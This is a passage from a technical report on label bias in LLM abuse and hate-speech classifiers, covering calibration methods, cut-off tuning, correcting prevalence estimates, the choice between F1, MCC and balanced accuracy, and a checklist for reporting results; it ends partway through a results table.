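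Despite these averages, supervised calibration sometimes did poorly on hate speech. Batch calibration did better for Llama with four, eight and sixteen examples. With four examples, supervised calibration lowered Mistral's macro F1 from 0.55 to 0.37, and the results varied widely between seeds. Four examples are very little evidence for deciding whether to reverse a model's scores. Supervised calibration is also slower. With eight examples, it took between 43 and 260 seconds to classify 256 texts, compared with about 11 seconds for the simpler methods.

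Tan and colleagues designed surprise calibration for prompts whose examples change with every text. For each example, it records the surprise (negative log-probability) of the correct label and the log-probability of each wrong one. If the correct label is "abusive" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the values are −log 0.1 = 2.30 for "abusive" and log 0.9 = −0.11 for "harmless". A small neural network processes these values in order and produces an adjustment for each class, which is added to the label's log-probability. Training the network requires labelled texts beyond those in the prompt.

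With three examples per prompt, surprise calibration raised average accuracy on eight datasets from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration raised it to 76.5% and 78.8%, respectively. On YouTube spam comments, the dataset closest to content moderation, surprise calibration raised the smaller model's accuracy from 86.5% to 90.6%, but contextual calibration lowered it to 78.8%.

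The size of the surprise may contribute little to these gains. In one test, Tan and colleagues replaced every value with +1 or −1, which left only the sequence of labels. On one inference dataset, the smaller model's accuracy was 66.8% without correction, 76.3% with the full values and 77.0% with the ±1 values. On another, the figures were 72.7%, 78.2% and 77.3%. Most of the benefit on these datasets therefore seems to come from learning an adjustment from labelled data.

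### Labels with several tokens

The methods above are simplest when each label is a single token. A longer label such as "not abusive" needs a further correction, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each extra token usually makes the product smaller. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, correct for length by taking the nth root of the probability of a label with n tokens. They then divide the result by the same quantity for an empty input:

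score(y) = P(y | x)^(1/n) / P(y | empty)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the single-token label "abusive" a probability of 0.30. For the two-token label "not abusive", it gives "not" 0.40 and then "abusive" 0.60, so the whole label gets 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and loses. Taking the square root to adjust for the two tokens raises the score of "not abusive" to 0.49, and it wins. But the second token of a label is often easy to predict from the first, which inflates the adjusted scores of longer labels. To correct for this, each score can be divided by the same label's score for an empty input. If those scores are 0.20 for "abusive" and 0.60 for "not abusive", the results are 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and 0.49/0.60 = 0.82, so "abusive" wins.

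With five examples in the prompt, this method raised the average macro F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets from 0.54 to 0.64. On Banking77, a set of customer questions with 77 possible labels, macro F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.60. Contextual calibration without the length correction averaged only 0.15, because it strongly favoured long labels.

These gains may not extend to abuse detection. The method lowered macro F1 from 0.84 to 0.78 on a four-topic news dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on a five-label sentiment dataset. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this to the simple labels and to the fact that five examples already covered nearly every class. Most abuse-detection prompts with examples also have simple labels and cover nearly every class. Choosing two labels with the same number of tokens avoids the length problem. The method also relies on an empty input, which may not be neutral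 when the task is to find abuse.

### Changing the prompt

A prompt can state how common each label is. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2-Chat, whose average bias towards the abusive class was +139%. The bias fell to +82% when the prompt gave the frequencies as numbers and to −9% when it described them in words. Although the description in words gave the better balance, it also lowered average macro F1. Like ranking comments and labelling a fixed share, this method requires a good estimate of the true frequencies.

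Adding retrieved examples to the prompt is a more promising remedy when there are labelled texts to search. In the log-fault benchmark, this often brought the predicted-positive rate closer to the true share of positives. Patel and colleagues point out that neither contextual nor batch calibration had the same effect, and suggest that retrieval works because it supplies labelled cases relevant to each query. The longer prompts raised the cost of using Claude Haiku 4.5 from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 incidents.

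Retrieval also makes calibration harder, since each text has its own prompt and possibly its own offset. Contextual calibration needs three extra calls in total when the prompt is fixed, but three for every text when the examples are retrieved.

The choice of fixed examples also affects F1. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama-2 7B five different sets of eight examples for each task. The average F1 was 0.57 with the best set for each task, 0.36 with the worst, and 0.47 overall. Choosing the set with the most even accuracy across classes gave 0.55. Choosing the set with the most even average probabilities gave only 0.46, so even probabilities are a poor basis for choosing examples. Reif and Schwartz made these choices using the test labels, so a user with a small validation set should expect smaller gains.

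Re-ordering the examples can also help, but no general rule identifies the better order in advance, and re-ordering made no difference where a model strongly preferred one label word. Averaging the log-odds over several orders is safer. In the earlier four-example illustration, one order gave an offset of −0.2 and the reverse gave +0.8. Their average, +0.3, is the model's preference without examples. In this simple case, averaging removes the effect of order but leaves the preference for a particular word, and it doubles the number of calls.

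### Tuning the cut-off on labelled comments

The most direct method is to label a sample of comments, record the model's log-odds for each, and choose the cut-off that maximizes whichever metric the user prefers, such as F1 or recall at an acceptable false-positive rate. This requires no assumption about empty inputs or equal classes.

The simplest version is to try every possible cut-off and keep the one with the highest F1. This works well with a large sample, but in a small one a few unusual comments may determine which cut-off scores highest. At a prevalence of 13%, a random sample of 100 comments contains only about 13 abusive ones.

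Fitting a curve makes better use of a small sample. One procedure has four steps:

1. Label a sample with equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments.
2. Fit w and b by logistic regression, so that w × ℓ(x) + b gives the log-odds that a comment in the sample is abusive.
3. Add log(p/(1 − p)) to adjust for the true prevalence, p.
4. Label a comment abusive if its adjusted probability is more than half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

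In the example with 13% abusive comments, a large balanced sample would give w = 2 and b = 0, and the adjustment is log(0.13/0.87) = −1.90. The highest possible F1 is 0.65, so the cut-off is a probability of 0.32. Solving 2ℓ − 1.90 = log(0.32/0.68) gives a cut-off of about 0.58 on the original scale. The model then labels about 14% of the comments abusive, and its F1 is 0.65, up from 0.58 before the correction.

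The number of labels needed depends on how much the scores vary. Bhatt and Ivanova tried samples of 20 to 1,000 items and found that 100 generally gave a stable correction, with only small gains from more. In the example, the midpoint between the class averages would have a standard error of 0.10 with 50 comments from each class, and 0.15 with 13 abusive and 87 harmless comments. But finding 50 abusive comments by random sampling would mean labelling about 385 comments. Searching by keyword is quicker, but the abusive comments it finds may have different scores from typical ones.

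The labelled sample must be separate from the test set, or the reported F1 will be too high. The cut-off also needs retuning whenever the prompt, model or source of the comments changes.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can improve the ranking as well as the cut-off. Reif and Schwartz fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on 16 labelled texts per task using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This improved performance far more than contextual or domain-context calibration did and made accuracy more even across the classes.

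But the average label probabilities became less even. With eight or sixteen examples in the prompt, leave-one-out calibration performed nearly as well, with less label bias and much less computation. Some bias remained after both methods.

Fine-tuning can also create label bias, as it did for some classifiers in the Danish study by Adl Zarabi and colleagues. A fine-tuned model therefore needs its predicted-positive rate checked, just as a prompted model does, and its cut-off may also need tuning.

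### What the methods need from the model

Every method that adjusts a model's scores needs access to them. Open models give this access, but a commercial API may return only text or the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens.

| Method | Token probabilities | Labelled texts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Yes | None beyond the prompt | An empty input may not be neutral |
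| Domain-context calibration | Yes | None beyond the prompt | Random words may favour one label |
| Batch calibration | Yes | None beyond the prompt | Fails when classes are unequal |
| Prior matching | Yes | None beyond the prompt | Needs the right target and reliable probabilities |
| Leave-one-out calibration | Yes | Examples in the prompt | Unreliable with few examples |
| RBCorr | Yes | About 100 | Rarely transfers to another prompt |
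| Supervised calibration | Yes | Examples in the prompt | Slow, and unstable with few examples |
| Surprise calibration | Yes, for each example too | Extra training texts | Needs a separately trained network |
| Normalised calibration | Yes, for every token of every label | None beyond the prompt | Can hurt when labels are few and simple |
| Tuned cut-off | Yes, or another score | A small sample | Overfits a small sample |
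| Stated label frequencies | No | Enough to estimate the frequencies | Can lower accuracy |
| Retrieved examples | No | A searchable collection | Costs more per text |
| Fine-tuning | No, but needs the weights or a tuning service | 16 or more | Can create a new bias |

Surprise calibration and normalised calibration need the most information from the model. Surprise calibration needs the probabilities of the labels inside the prompt, and normalised calibration needs the probability of every complete label, including those the model didn't choose.

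When an API returns only text, a researcher can ask the model for a numerical score, such as the probability that a comment is abusive, and tune a cut-off on that score. Models often repeat a few round numbers, which limits how finely the cut-off can be adjusted. The researcher can also ask the same question many times with some randomness and use the share of "abusive" answers as the score. But with 20 answers per comment, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 will usually both produce a score of 1, so this method can't separate the comments on which a strongly biased model is almost certain.

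## What does label bias do to estimates of how common abuse is?

Platforms and social scientists often use LLM labels to estimate a rate, such as the share of comments that are abusive. Label bias can make the estimate badly wrong, even though nobody acts on the individual labels. When abuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can double the estimate. A model that mostly flags the wrong comments can also produce an accurate estimate, if it happens to miss as many abusive comments as it wrongly flags.

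### The measured share

Suppose a share p of all comments is abusive. The estimate, or measured share, is the model's predicted-positive rate. As in the 100-comment example, it follows from the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

measured share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Subtracting the true share, p, leaves the error:

error = FPR × (1 − p) − (1 − TPR) × p

The first term is the share of false alarms and the second is the share of misses. When p is small, false alarms usually matter more. Missing a tenth of the abuse lowers the estimate by a tenth of the true share, while false alarms can raise it to many times that share.

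*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an LLM to estimate the share of views that go to content that violates its policies. If that share is 0.1%, the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, and the model catches every violation, about half of the detections are false and the estimate is nearly twice the true value. If the model catches only 90% of the violations, the estimate is still 90% too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly for a low false-positive rate, while keeping recall above a minimum.

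False alarms also matter when the class is less rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated an LLM labelling radiology reports, 10% of which described a disease. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 10%, only about 53% of its positive labels were correct. Misses matter more when the class is common. Of the tweets Kotte used to test classification of opinions on abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but the three models labelled 28% to 44% as opposed.

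Current models overestimate abuse too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested models on news comments, 7.6% of which crowd raters had called toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 27% and the older Qwen2.5-7B 57%. Haiku caught 65.0% of the toxic comments but also flagged 18.8% of the others, so nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms by the raters' standard. Sonnet caught more of the toxic comments (74.6%), but its estimate was worse because it also flagged more of the others (23.2%). Both Claude models were given the raters' question and definitions, so a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

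### Errors that cancel

The measured share is exactly right when false alarms and misses are equally common, which happens when

p = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

Gemma came close to this point by accident. If its error rates on the Tigrinya comments from Gaim and colleagues held for ordinary ones, of which 14.3% are abusive, the measured shares would be

no examples: 0.739 × 0.143 + 0.505 × 0.857 = 0.54
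four examples: 0.216 × 0.143 + 0.120 × 0.857 = 0.13

The four-example prompt estimates that 13.4% of comments are abusive, close to the true 13.3%, even though fewer than a quarter of the comments it flags are abusive. The estimate is close only because, at this rate of abuse, the prompt happens to flag about as many harmless comments as it misses abusive ones. A platform using it to track abuse could miss large changes. The estimate would rise only to 14.7% if 28.6% of comments were abusive, and would still be 12% if none were.

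Kotte found that errors also cancelled out in a real test. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets in a set and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but it labelled 43.0% of the set hateful, which was exactly the true share. With the same error rates, it would label 28% of tweets hateful in a collection where only 10% were.

A prompt that reduces errors can still make the estimate less accurate. When Kotte let Zephyr reason briefly before answering, Zephyr missed only 20.2% of the hateful tweets. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the non-hateful tweets, slightly fewer than before. But the two kinds of error no longer cancelled out, and the estimated share of hateful tweets rose to 47.0%.

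Errors that cancel can also make a good classifier look better than it is. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier with a true-positive rate of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 26.5%. The paper attributes the small change to the low false-positive rate. But the estimate also happens to be close to 25%, the share of flawed add-ons at which this classifier's false positives and missed flaws cancel. If only 5% of the add-ons had flaws, it would flag 9.6%.

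### Accuracy is a poor guide

A classifier's accuracy depends on its total number of errors, but the error in its estimate of how common abuse is depends on the difference between false alarms and misses. A classifier with 85% accuracy mislabels 15% of items, so its estimate can be anywhere from 15 percentage points too low, if every error is a miss, to 15 points too high, if every error is a false alarm.

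Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, had four models label 2,459 YouTube replies to news and satire videos, using up to five prompts. The results were clearest for whether a reply was rational. Most combinations of model and prompt had an accuracy of 0.84 or 0.85, yet their estimates of the share of rational replies varied widely. All but four of the estimates differed significantly from the human coders' figure, and those four all came from Llama 3.3 70B.

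Choosing the combination with the best F1 didn't solve the problem. When Stolwijk and colleagues compared the rationality of replies to satire with that of replies to other videos, combinations with a higher F1 tended to be further from the human result. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human coders, so averaging their estimates would not remove the errors they share.

### The adjusted count

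If the two error rates are known, the formula for the measured share can be solved for p:

p = (measured share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. The error rates come from a sample with human labels, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. For Gemma without examples, the calculation is

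p = (0.538 − 0.505) / (0.739 − 0.505) = 0.033 / 0.234 = 0.14

This recovers the true share because the 0.538 came from the same two rates. In practice, both rates are estimates, and dividing by a small difference between them magnifies any error. Gemma's rates with four examples differ by only 0.096, so putting the false-positive rate at 0.130 instead of 0.120 would lower the corrected estimate from 14% to 4%.

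The difference between the rates is called Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The table shows approximate standard errors when 14.3% of comments are abusive, each classifier's rates come from 450 abusive and 450 harmless comments, and the model then labels a very large collection.

| Classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Difference | Standard error of the corrected share |
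|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, four examples | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 14 points |
| Gemma, no examples | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 3.5 points |
| Add-on classifier in *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 1.3 points |

For Gemma with four examples, a 95% interval would run from zero to about 40%. The uncorrected estimate of 13% looked precise only because it didn't include the uncertainty about the model's errors.

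Intervals this wide appear in published work. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) used LLM judges to estimate how often other models give authoritarian answers, and corrected the results with the adjusted count. For one model, the corrected rate was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

The formula can also give a negative share, when the measured share is below the estimated false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero. That zero means only that positive labels were no more common than false alarms alone would be, so there may still have been real cases.

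For very rare classes, the correction can fail even with a good classifier. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, notes that when only about one report in a thousand is a true case, a false-positive rate even slightly above zero can produce more false positives than true cases. The study therefore applied the correction only within a group of reports where apparent cases were about a thousand times as common. Any cases outside such a group need a separate check.

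### New prompt, new rates

The error rates are specific to a model, a prompt and a kind of text. Correcting Gemma's measured share from the four-example prompt with its error rates from the prompt without examples would give (0.134 − 0.505)/0.234, or −159%, which is clearly impossible. A smaller change in the prompt can produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. If Kotte had corrected Zephyr's 47.0% using the error rates from the original prompt, the result would have been 52%, further from the true 43.0% than the uncorrected figure.

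A new source of comments or an update to the model can also change the rates. Dobi and colleagues handle this by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. They draw it the same way as the main sample because widely viewed or risky content may be harder to label, and a convenient test set would not reflect that. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected share. It applies the adjusted count when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between LLM and human labels approaches the smallest change the platform wants to detect. For Gemma with four examples, the false-positive rate is about nine-tenths of the measured share.

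Even newly measured error rates can mislead if they vary within the dataset. Yue and Vance found that Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, but 51% of those with four or more such words. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's false-positive rate rises with depth. With each level of reply, the share of comments labeled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points in the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's.

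The adjusted count more than doubles the slope of this false trend, to 2.02 points. It subtracts the same false-positive rate at every level, which leaves the slope unchanged, and then divides by 0.46. A correction with separate rates for each level would avoid this, but it would need many more human labels. The false rise also became steeper when Yue and Vance changed the prompt to tell Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic.

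### Combining LLM labels with human ones

Another approach is to have people check some of the labels and estimate how often each label is right. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) did this with 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. A fine-tuned Llama model labeled 3,850 segments of text for signs of four problems, and people reviewed 250 of them. For each label the model gave, the researchers calculated how often reviewers changed it, then applied those proportions to the whole collection. They repeated this 10,000 times with resampled reviews to get an interval.

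| Any evidence of | Logs, according to the model | Logs, after correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model had often labeled drinking as drug use, and a stay in a hotel or hospital as homelessness. The corrected figures are much more credible than the raw ones, but they may still be too close to the model's, because the reviewers judged each segment against the model's label, which could have encouraged them to agree. The proportions also depend on how common each problem is, so they apply only to these logs.

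Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. People label a random sample, and the LLM labels both that sample and the rest of the collection. The version called PPI++, as given in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, is

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (LLM share in collection − LLM share in sample)

Suppose people label 15.0% of a sample abusive, while the LLM flags 27.0% of the sample and 25.4% of the whole collection. The LLM flags more of the sample, so the sample probably contains slightly more abuse than the collection does. With λ = 0.3, the estimate becomes 15.0 + 0.3 × (25.4 − 27.0), or 14.5%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ is close to zero if the LLM's labels are only weakly correlated with the human ones.

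This method doesn't require constant error rates, because the LLM's bias appears in both of its shares and cancels out. The LLM's labels make the estimate more precise only if they are good. At a true share of 14.3%, adding labels as accurate as Haiku's would improve precision about as much as collecting 16% more human labels. Gemma's labels with four examples would be equivalent to about 1% more human labels, and the add-on classifier's to about twice as many human labels.

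Human labels alone, from a random sample of 900 comments, would estimate a share of 14.3% with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is smaller than any standard error in the table of adjusted counts. The adjusted count is more useful when one set of error rates can be applied to many collections, provided the rates stay the same across them.

Random samples are inefficient when abuse is rare. Dobi and colleagues sample content more often if many people saw it or a separate model rated it risky, then give those items less weight in the estimate. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone. Pinterest uses an LLM to label the samples, but the same design works with human labels.

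Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, uses the LLM's scores to choose which comments people should label, then corrects the LLM's predictions with those labels. In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its intervals for trends were about three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning, an earlier method that samples comments uniformly. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity that appeared in Haiku's labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) combines human labels with the LLM's probabilities instead of its final answers, and its tests include a hate-speech dataset.

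## What should be reported beside F1?

A paper that compares prompts should publish the confusion matrix for each one, with the predicted-positive rate next to the true share of positive items. Other summary scores avoid some of F1's weaknesses, but none shows which label a model overuses or is enough to choose a prompt for a platform.

### How five other measures behave

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class that the model labels correctly:

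balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A constant classifier scores 0.5 at any prevalence.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true and predicted labels, coded as 0 and 1. If TP and TN are the counts of correct positive and negative labels, and FP and FN the counts of false alarms and misses,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

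It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. For a constant classifier the formula gives 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, suggest treating as 0. An equivalent form shows where label bias enters. With prevalence p and predicted-positive rate q,

MCC = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

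The area under the ROC curve (AUC) and average precision both use the model's scores and need no cut-off. To calculate average precision, we go down the list of comments from the highest score to the lowest, multiply each rise in recall by the precision at that point, and add up the results. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence.

The table shows these measures for the 100 comments from the start of the report, 20 of which are abusive. Only the cut-off changes in two of the columns, and only the class balance changes in the last two.

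| Measure | Original | Stricter cut-off | Looser cut-off | 50% abusive | 5% abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-positive rate | 30% | 12% | 55% | 45% | 22% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average precision | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Positive-class F1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

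AUC and average precision don't change with the cut-off, so they can't show that it is misplaced. Balanced accuracy and MCC do change, but they don't show the direction of the error. MCC is almost the same when the model flags 12 comments as when it flags 30. Only the predicted-positive rate shows that the model has gone from under-labelling to over-labelling, but it doesn't show whether the model flagged the right comments.

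Balanced accuracy and AUC stay the same when only the prevalence changes, which makes them useful for comparing results across datasets. But they can be high even when most of the items a classifier flags are false positives. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that catches 80% of positives and flags 10% of negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 at any prevalence, but its precision falls from 0.89 when half of the items are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

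Average precision shows this kind of deterioration, but it should be reported with a baseline. In another of their examples, it fell from 0.884 to 0.354 when the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, while AUC stayed at 0.866. The lower figure is still far above the roughly 0.01 that a random ranking would get.

AUC also requires real scores. If a model returns only labels, software will still calculate an "AUC" from them, but the result equals the balanced accuracy.

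### Which of Gemma's prompts is better?

The next table compares Gemma's two prompts on the Tigrinya comments. The columns for 14.3% again assume that the error rates from the balanced test set hold for ordinary comments.

| Measure | No examples, 50% abusive | Four examples, 50% abusive | No examples, 14.3% abusive | Four examples, 14.3% abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
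| MCC | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Macro F1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The prompt without examples has higher balanced accuracy and MCC at both class balances, whereas the ranking by macro F1 reverses from one balance to the other. This consistency favours balanced accuracy and MCC as measures, but it doesn't make the prompt without examples the right choice for every platform.

On 1,000 ordinary comments, the prompt without examples would catch about 75 more abusive comments than the four-example prompt and wrongly flag about 330 more harmless ones, or 4.4 extra false flags for each extra abusive comment caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag. The same calculation can include flagging nothing and flagging everything, neither of which needs a model.

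| A miss is as bad as | Option with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3.3 false flags | Flag nothing |
| 3.3 to 4.4 false flags | Gemma with four examples |
| 4.4 to 11.4 false flags | Gemma without examples |
| More than 11.4 false flags | Flag everything |

The four-example prompt is the best option only in a narrow range, which none of the scores above makes clear.

Balanced accuracy weights a miss (1 − p)/p times as heavily as a false flag, where p is the prevalence. That ratio is 6 at a prevalence of 14.3% and 49 at 2%, and few platforms would choose a ratio of 49. F1 can reflect a user's priorities just as poorly. Baygin and colleagues compared five cut-offs for one set of scores, weighting a miss 20 times as heavily as a false flag. The cut-off chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1 on the test data (0.74) but also the highest weighted error. The cut-off with the lowest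 weighted error had the lowest F1 (0.52).

A study that compares groups also needs error rates for each group, because a single score for the whole dataset can't show whether the errors differ between groups. When Stolwijk and colleagues compared replies to satire with replies to other videos, most combinations of model and prompt gave a correlation between video type and rationality that differed significantly from the human coders' result. The exceptions all used a prompt adapted from another study's coding instructions, and one of them tied for the lowest macro F1, 0.45.

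### The debate over F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Chicco and Jurman argue that MCC should replace both F1 and accuracy for two-class problems. In one of their examples, there are 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones, and a classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick. Its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

F1 is high in this example because the positive class is common. Labelling everyone sick would also give an F1 of 0.95, so a reader who knew that baseline would not be impressed. In abuse detection the positive class is usually rare, and in the paper's two examples with rare positives, F1 was low too (0.17 and 0.29). The paper's balanced example is more relevant to abuse datasets. In that example, a classifier caught 47 of 50 positives but also flagged 45 of 50 negatives, for an F1 of 0.66 and an MCC of 0.07.

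The evidence from real data is weaker. On gene measurements from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer, the classifier with the best F1 detected 92% of the cancers and correctly identified 52% of the healthy people. The classifier with the best MCC detected 85% of the cancers and correctly identified 69% of the healthy people. Chicco and Jurman prefer the second, but a doctor who worries most about missed cancers might prefer the first. The results are averages over ten runs, but each test set had only about 12 people.

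The choice between F1 and MCC matters less when abuse is rare and the model passes nearly all harmless comments. As the number of correctly passed comments grows, MCC approaches √(precision × recall), which is usually close to F1. With 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, F1 is 0.900 however many comments are correctly passed. Baygin and colleagues show that MCC is −0.10 with no correctly passed comments and 0.899 with 10,000. The two scores differ widely mainly on balanced test sets, or when a model flags a large share of harmless comments, as Gemma does.

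MCC can be used to detect a constant classifier at any class balance, but its value still depends on prevalence, although Chicco and Jurman describe it as unaffected by the problem of imbalanced data. For the classifier that catches 80% of positives and flags 10% of negatives, MCC falls from 0.70 when 50% of examples are positive to 0.07 when 0.1% are.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) objects that MCC can become unstable under extreme imbalance because it depends on a cut-off. Chicco and Jurman acknowledge that it can fluctuate in extreme cases. But F1 has the same weakness. Suppose 5 of 1,000 comments are abusive and a model flags four comments, two of them correctly. F1 and MCC are both 0.44. If the model also flags a third abusive comment, both rise to 0.60.

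*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing LLM judges because F1 and macro F1 depend on the class balance of the labelled set. This argument is strong when the aim is to estimate how common something is, because the adjusted count becomes unstable as balanced accuracy approaches 0.5. It is weaker for a moderation queue, where the number of false alarms matters, because balanced accuracy does not show that number.

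The use of AUC is also disputed. In 2020, Chicco and Jurman recommended MCC when the cut-off is fixed, and the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves when it isn't. Chicco and Jurman (2023) went further in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* defends the opposite view. The statistician David Hand had earlier objected that AUC implies different costs of error for different classifiers. Hand and colleagues proposed improvements, which Ferri and colleagues partly rebutted.

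AUC and MCC are most useful together for studying label bias. A high AUC with an MCC near zero suggests a misplaced cut-off.

### What papers report now

*A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho, 2025) is the best survey of practice. It covers journal articles from January 2022 to September 2024 and records how each dealt with imbalanced classes. Of the papers on hate speech, 31% dealt with the imbalance, 17% partly did and 51% did not. Of the 15 papers on cyberbullying in its table, six dealt with it, three partly did and six did not.

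These figures are only a rough guide to research on prompted LLMs. Most of the papers fine-tuned BERT-type models, and the survey left out conference papers. A paper can also count as having handled imbalance just by changing its training data, such as by duplicating rare examples, without publishing anything that would reveal label bias. The survey describes two hate-speech papers that each tested zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and its table lists both as not handling imbalance.

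The most common remedy was to use weighted metrics such as weighted F1, which averages the class F1 scores in proportion to class size. Weighting makes the problem worse when abuse is rare, because the common class dominates the average. If 14.3% of comments are abusive, a classifier that never flags anything has a weighted F1 of 0.79, while Gemma with four examples would score 0.78.

### A reporting list

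Seven items would have prevented most of the misreadings described in this report.

1. The confusion matrix for every prompt, as counts. Every measure that depends only on the labels follows from it. Without it, readers must work backwards from rounded scores, as with the Tigrinya results. Baygin and colleagues describe a check that tries every possible pair of correct counts to see whether any reproduces all the published scores. Averages over several runs can fail this check without any mistake, so authors should publish a matrix for each run.

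2. The predicted-positive rate beside the prevalence, for each dataset. Patel and colleagues recommend reporting this rate with F1 as standard practice, because near-constant answers earned respectable F1 scores in their benchmark. Older methods need the check too. A small neural network that they trained on normal logs had an F1 of 0.70, above the average of either main LLM, but it labelled 74% of incidents anomalous when half were. Claude's average rate of 52% shows why each dataset needs its own figure.

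3. The scores of constant classifiers. Without them, ScandiBERT's F1 of 0.66 on balanced Danish comments looks like a success.

4. Results at the natural class balance, as Adl Zarabi and colleagues recommend, or estimates re-weighted from a balanced test set and marked as such. The reversal in Gemma's macro F1 shows why this matters.

5. Several sets of examples, each in more than one order, with the spread of the results. Order alone can reverse a model's preferred label. Five sets, each in its original and reversed order, would be a reasonable minimum. The spread should cover the predicted-positive rate as well as F1, because two runs that flag 10% and 90% of comments average a harmless-looking 50%.

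6. The rule for invalid answers, and how many there were in each true class under each prompt. Otherwise a parser's failures can pass for an effect of the examples, as in the news-topic experiment.

7. The data and the measure used to choose the cut-off, the prompt and the final model. Adl Zarabi and colleagues retrained BERT classifiers that had collapsed to a near-constant answer, up to five times, and kept the attempt with the highest F1 on the test set. They warn that these scores are optimistic. Picking the best of 44 combinations of model and prompt on 85 comments carries the same risk.

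Authors should also name the positive class and the F1 formula. In one example from Baygin and colleagues, swapping which class counts as positive raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 with the same predictions. Publishing each item's predicted label under both prompts would also let readers test the difference between prompts on the same texts.

### A model results table

The table below applies the list to Gemma on the 900 Tigrinya comments. The counts were worked out earlier from the scores that Gaim and colleagues published. The intervals cover the uncertainty from having only 450 comments in each class, but not the uncertainty from the choice of examples, which could matter more.

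| Item | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments: caught / missed | 333 / 117 | 97 / 353 |
| Harmless comments: flagged / passed | 227 / 223 | 54 / 396 |
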